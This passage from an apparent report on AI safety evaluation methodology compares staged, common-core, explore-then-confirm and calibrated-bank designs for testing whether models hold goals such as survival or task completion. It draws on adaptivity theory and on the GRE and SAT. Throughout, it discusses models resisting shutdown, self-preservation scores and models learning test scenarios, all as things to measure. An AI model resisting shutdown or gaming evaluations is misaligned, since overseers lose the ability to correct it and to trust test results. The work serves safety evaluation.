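A staged test also catches some mistakes that a one-at-a-time search can't. Suppose the agent with a limit of 10 gives one wrong response. The four-test search can't detect the mistake, because any pattern of responses fits some limit. In the two-stage test, two of the six possible mistakes produce a contradiction, such as refusing 4 points but paying 8. In the fixed suite, 13 of the 15 do. If the agent misreads the price of 8 and refuses, the two-stage test misses the mistake and, like the four-test search, reports a limit of 7.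 Adding the prices just outside the remaining range to the second batch would reveal this mistake, because the agent would pay 9 after refusing 8. The test would then take eight runs instead of six.

### How close a few stages can come to full adaptivity

The same pattern holds for hypotheses that have no natural order. In *The Power of Adaptivity for Stochastic Submodular Cover*, Ghuge, Gupta and Nagarajan (2021) prove that with *s* hypotheses and *r* rounds, the number of tests relative to the best fully adaptive plan grows roughly as *s*^(1/*r*), and that for some problems no *r*-round plan can do much better. In their experiments on identifying one hypothesis among about 400 (real data) or 10,000 (synthetic data), about six rounds did as well as full adaptivity. Their main theorem lets the tester stop partway through a round. If every round must be a complete batch, the guarantee holds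 only when the tester accepts a small chance of not finishing.

*Stochastic Submodular Cover with Limited Adaptivity* (2018) gives an example in which a second round of testing greatly reduces the number of tests needed. An analogous case for goal attribution is a broad scenario that shows which of 100 specific suspicions about a model is worth following up. A two-stage tester runs the broad scenario and then the right specific one. A tester who has to fix the order in advance runs about fifty specific scenarios on average before reaching the right one.

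Esfandiari, Karbasi and Mirrokni (2019), in *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity*, consider a tester who can run *k* of *n* tests and wants the most value from them. Picking the most valuable test at every step, using all earlier results, guarantees at least 63% of what the best possible plan achieves. They prove that a batched version guarantees almost the same share, with a number of batches that grows in proportion to log *n* × log *k*. The tester adds tests to a batch until the best test chosen without the pending results is worth noticeably less, on average, than the best test chosen with them, and then runs the batch.

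In the price example, the tester would stop adding tests to the batch almost immediately. While the response to a price of 8 is pending, a test at 12 is useful only if the agent pays 8, so choosing it early is worth half as much as choosing a test after seeing the result. Scenarios about unrelated behaviors can share a batch, because the result of one doesn't change the value of another.

Esfandiari and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a constant share of the best plan's value with fewer than about log *n* batches. Their proof uses an example like this one. An auditor has 1,023 scenarios in ten families, which contain 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 scenarios. The auditor doesn't know which scenario belongs to which family, but running one reveals every member of its family. Running ten scenarios one at a time lets the auditor skip the families already seen and cover all ten, while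 picking ten at once covers only about 3.7 on average, because about half of the scenarios belong to the largest family.

Batches of a fixed size can also do badly, so the evidence should determine where each batch ends. All of these batch guarantees for a fixed budget assume that a test never becomes more valuable as results come in. Goal attribution can violate this assumption. For example, a scenario that distinguishes a survival goal from a task-completion goal may show little until another scenario has shown that the model doesn't mistake shutdown notices for puzzles.

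### Why the GRE and the SAT use stages

Makers of educational tests have decades of experience with this choice. From 1993 to 2011, the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, adapted after every question. *The Research Foundation for the GRE revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) gives the reasons its maker, ETS, changed to two stages. Test takers couldn't skip questions or go back. The internet had also made it easier to share memorized questions, so ETS had to limit how often each question appeared, which made it harder and more expensive to measure everyone equally well. ETS first planned to return to a fixed test, but a fixed test would have taken too long to reach the required accuracy.

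In the revised GRE, each person answers 20 questions of mostly average difficulty, and the number of right answers determines whether the next 20 are easy, medium or hard. ETS assembles these sections into sets called panels before anyone takes them, and rebuilds any panel that fails its specifications. The score also depends on the difficulty of the second section, so in one panel 20 right answers out of 40 earned 146, 149 or 153 points. People near a cutoff sometimes get the wrong section, but for most of the scale this changed their expected score by no more than about 0.3 points, compared with a standard error of about 3. ETS also tried more complicated staged designs and found that they didn't improve reliability enough to justify the added complexity.

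The SAT, the college admissions test, also moved to two stages when it went digital. College Board's *Assessment Framework for the Digital SAT Suite* gives several reasons. The test takes about two hours instead of nearly three, with no loss of precision. Because the questions in each module are fixed before the test, students can move freely within a module and the test can continue through a brief loss of connection. Each student also gets a unique version, which makes cheating harder.

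Some of these reasons don't apply to AI testing. A language model doesn't need to go back and change an answer, and researchers can restart a run that loses its connection. But researchers do have reason to check test sets in advance and to limit how often each scenario appears. The exams also depend on a large supply of people to try out new questions, which AI testers mostly lack. The SAT mixes a few unscored questions into every test, and students can't tell which ones they are, so the statistics on new questions come from people who are trying to answer correctly.

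Exams have moved both toward and away from staged testing. Agrawal's *TOEFL iBT Updates Coming January 2026* describes a change to stages in the reading and listening sections of ETS's English test. The US accounting exam dropped its staged multiple-choice sections in 2024, according to TXCPA's *What Changes Are Coming to the 2024 CPA Exam?* (2023). AICPA's *Infrastructure changes to the CPA Exam in 2024* (2022) explains the full set of changes as a way to make the exam less complex to construct, improve the software and allow more flexible delivery. A review in the GRE volume rated staged tests low in complexity, but an organization that has to write and maintain the parallel sections can evidently still find the work excessive.

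### A common core with a tailored block

As Center for Assessment's *To Adapt or Not to Adapt?* (2025) argues, scores from adaptive exams can be compared even when test takers get different questions, because the scores are on the same scale. For AI systems the scale is less secure, since a scenario that brings out misbehavior in one developer's models may not do so in another's. Giving every system a *common core* of identical scenarios reduces the dependence on the scale.

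Researchers first give every model the same core block of scenarios, the same number of times. They then use each model's responses to choose its tailored block, which they can run all at once because they fix it as soon as the core results are in. Finally, they fit an item response model to all the data and use the core block to put the models on one scale. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on making benchmarks cheaper and describes similar methods for tests of ability. These methods give a new model a small shared set of questions, look for earlier models with similar answers, and use those models to choose the remaining questions and to predict the new model's answers to the questions left out.

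Running the fixed core leaves fewer runs for tailored scenarios. In the simplest item response model, a run contributes P × (1 − P) to the information about a model's position, where P is the probability of misbehavior, and the standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total information. Suppose a model misbehaves in about 5% of runs of the core scenarios, while a tailored scenario can bring that close to 50%. With 60 runs, the standard error is 0.59 if all of them use core scenarios, 0.26 if all are tailored, and 0.30 if 20 are core and 40 are tailored. The 20 core runs add almost nothing to precision, but the 40 tailored runs are enough to get most of the benefit of tailoring all 60.

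In return, researchers can compare the core results without any response model, but this comparison can detect only large differences. If each of the 20 scenarios runs once on each model, the smallest difference that can reach the usual 5% threshold in a paired test is six scenarios, all in the same direction, or 30 percentage points. For smaller differences, researchers have to rely on the tailored blocks and therefore on the link between them.

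The link can go wrong if some core scenarios work differently in different models. Suppose researchers estimate each scenario's resistance separately for two developers' models, then align the two scales so that the core has the same average resistance on both. Suppose also that one scenario in a core of twenty differs by 5 units between the models, roughly the gap between o3 and Grok 4 when the user's message told them to allow shutdown. The alignment will then be off by 0.25 units, almost as much as the standard error above. With a core of only five scenarios, it would be off by a full unit. A larger core makes such a scenario easier to spot and remove but uses more of the budget.

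A fixed core also becomes less useful over time, because every model is tested on the same scenarios and later models are more likely to have seen these in training than any others. Researchers can replace a quarter of the core each year and use the rest to link the old scale to the new one. After four years, none of the original scenarios remain, and comparisons with the first year depend on four successive links. If each link has an independent error of 0.2 units, the combined error is 0.4 units.

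The core can also help detect when a model has learned the test. Suppose a new model misbehaves in 5% of core runs but in 20% of runs of newly written scenarios, while older models misbehaved equally often in both. The new model may have learned the core scenarios. This check requires both old and new scenarios, so neither a fixed suite nor a fully adaptive test can provide it alone.

### Exploring first, then confirming

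In the third design, researchers first search adaptively for scenarios where the goal hypotheses predict different behavior. They write down what each hypothesis predicts, freeze the scenarios, the judge and the number of runs, and collect fresh samples from every model. Only the fresh samples count toward the result. Anybody can rerun the fixed part, even if the search depended on hunches or on an auditor model that its developer has since withdrawn.

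Gupta and colleagues recommend using two of Anthropic's open-source tools, Petri to discover behaviors and then Bloom to measure how common they are. Bloom lacks Petri's features for steering a conversation, such as rolling it back or writing the start of the target model's reply.

But Bloom also has an exploratory phase, in which users generate sample tests, check whether these capture the intended behavior, and revise the configuration and prompts until they do. They should therefore freeze the configuration after this phase and generate new scenarios for the measurement.

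A team that changes judge models between exploring and confirming could also mistake a difference between judges for a failure to replicate. Gupta and colleagues compared judge models' scores with human scores on 40 transcripts, and Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest correlation, at 0.86. They attribute this partly to having refined the judging prompts using failures by Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the second-highest correlation. When they had judges score the same transcripts again, the Claude models almost never changed a score, while GPT-5's scores varied considerably, especially on self-preservation.

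Moving from Petri to Bloom also confirms only a behavior, not a goal, because a survival goal and a task-completion goal may predict the same response in most of the new scenarios. To confirm a goal, researchers need a fixed set of scenarios in which the two goals predict different responses, such as one in which the model is shut down only after it finishes the task.

Such confirmation can take few runs. In the clarified scenario, a survival agent resists 70% of the time and a task agent 10%. If the agent has the task goal, nine fresh runs will typically favor that hypothesis by more than 1,000 to 1. This calculation assumes that the response model is right, so further runs are more useful on other frozen scenarios than on the same one.

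Fresh samples remove the effect of luck, but a comparison between models can still be unfair. Suppose two models each always misbehave in 20 of 200 possible scenarios and never in the rest, and the two sets of 20 are unrelated. If researchers explore with only the first model and freeze the 20 scenarios they find, the first model will misbehave in all 20 in the confirmatory run and the second in about 2, although the two are equally prone to misbehave overall. If the researchers had searched both models equally hard and frozen the scenarios found with either, each model would have misbehaved in about 53% of them. Lim and Neo's results suggest that this is a practical concern, because each of their three coding agents had the highest rate in a different situation.

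Confirmation also tests only the hypotheses that researchers thought of. The model that mistakes the shutdown notice for part of a puzzle half the time might resist in 50 of 100 fresh runs of the clarified scenario. The likelihood ratio would then favor survival over task completion by more than a billion billion to one. Yet a survival agent that resists 70% of the time would have less than a one in ten thousand chance of resisting in 50 or fewer of those runs. Researchers who publish the predicted rates as well as the ratio can see that neither hypothesis fits. They then have to go back to exploring, because they can't identify the right hypothesis from the frozen scenarios.

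Frozen scenarios, like any fixed suite, lose validity when they leak into training data, which Gupta and colleagues give as one reason for generating tests automatically. Researchers can instead freeze the generator's settings and produce new scenarios. But to compare models on identical scenarios, they then have to run all the models on the same new set, including older ones that may no longer be available.

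### Drawing from a calibrated bank

The last design is adaptive throughout but restricts what the program can choose. Researchers write a large bank of scenarios, run all of them on many existing models, and estimate how often each scenario brings out the behavior. They publish the bank, these estimates and the selection rule. To test a new model, the program draws scenarios partly at random, favoring the informative ones, and logs each scenario's probability of selection. An outsider can then recompute the result from the log.

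The selection rule has to leave every scenario some chance of being chosen. ATLAS draws only from the five most informative questions at each step, so the rest of the bank has no chance at that step, and its scores depend entirely on the item response model. If the program instead makes one draw in five from the whole bank with equal chances, every scenario has at least a fifth of the probability it would have under purely random selection. Researchers can then correct for uneven selection by inverse-probability weighting, and no run will have a weight above 5.

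Ling and colleagues describe methods that combine selection with a second kind of correction. A program uses earlier models' results to predict how the new model will respond to every item in the bank, tests the model on some of the items, and adjusts the prediction by the average error on those items. FAQ-PAI, one of these methods, directs more tests to items where its prediction is uncertain.

For example, suppose a bank has 1,000 scenarios, and earlier results suggest that the new model will misbehave 90% of the time in 100 of them and 1% of the time in the others, or 9.9% overall. Researchers run 100 scenarios drawn at random, once each. If the predictions are right, the prediction errors average about zero, and the corrected estimate has a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. The plain misbehavior rate in the same runs has a standard error of 3.0 points, so it would need about five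 times as many runs to be as precise.

If the predictions are wrong and the new model misbehaves only 40% of the time in those 100 scenarios, its true rate is 4.9%. The errors will average −5 points, so the corrected estimate is still right on average. Its standard error is 2.4 points, slightly larger than the plain rate's 2.2 points. Bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, as long as the draws are random with known probabilities.

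An estimate that relies on the bank's calibration alone has no such protection. Ling and colleagues warn that newer or unfamiliar models may respond differently from those used to choose the questions. After a large improvement in models, simple random sampling may do just as well. They add that a reduced test can preserve the overall ranking of models while distorting the gaps between them or swapping two that score closely. They recommend keeping complete logs of each test path.

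Calibrating a test bank for goals is a problem because it requires models whose goals are already known. Models with implanted goals could supply rough figures. Like any public suite, a published bank can also end up in training data. Comparing its results with those from a private set of scenarios would help reveal this.

### Whether hybrids keep both sets of advantages

Mixed designs keep strengths of both fixed and adaptive testing, but usually in different results. Scores on a common core of items can be compared without a response model but are imprecise, while the position estimated from the tailored block is precise but comparable only to the extent that the response model holds. A confirmatory run gives a simple error rate for a few frozen scenarios, but most of what researchers learned about the AI system's behavior may come from exploratory transcripts, which have no error rate.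 Quoting the precision of one part and the comparability of another would overstate what the test achieved.

Each added part also leaves fewer runs for the others. Suppose a team has 100 runs for each model and uses 20 for a core, 30 for staged search and 50 for confirmation. If the model misbehaves in 10% of confirmatory runs, the standard error of that rate is 4.2 percentage points, compared with 3.0 if all 100 runs had been confirmatory. Coverage requirements have a similar effect. Center for Assessment notes that adaptive state exams lose much of their efficiency because they have to cover all the material taught, and a safety audit with a long list of required behaviors would lose efficiency for the same reason.

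How much a hybrid saves therefore depends on what the team would have done otherwise. The table's figures for stages apply to ordered hypotheses and agents that respond without error.

| Design | Savings | Comparability | Simple inference | Auditability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed suite | None: 15 tests for 16 hypotheses, 255 for 256 | Direct, until models learn or recognize the scenarios | Yes | Easy to rerun if the scenarios are public |
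| One test at a time | Largest: 4 and 8 tests | Depends on the response model | Likelihood ratios are simple, error rates need the selection rule | Hard to rerun |
| Stages | Most of the saving: 6 tests for 16, and 30 (two stages) or 12 (four) for 256 | Direct on the first batch only | Few paths to simulate | Researchers can publish every batch in advance |
| Common core and tailored block | Most of the saving, minus the runs spent on the core | Direct but imprecise on the core, through the link elsewhere | Simple for the core only | Core easy to rerun, tailored block needs the selection rule |
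| Explore, then confirm | Saves on finding scenarios, not on measuring them | Direct on frozen scenarios, if the search treated models equally | Simple for the fresh runs | Confirmation easy to rerun, search often impossible |
| Calibrated bank with random selection | Large once the bank exists, but calibration is expensive | Through the scale, or through weighted rates for the whole bank | Needs weighting or correction, with known probabilities | Full logs allow recomputation, a published rule allows reruns |
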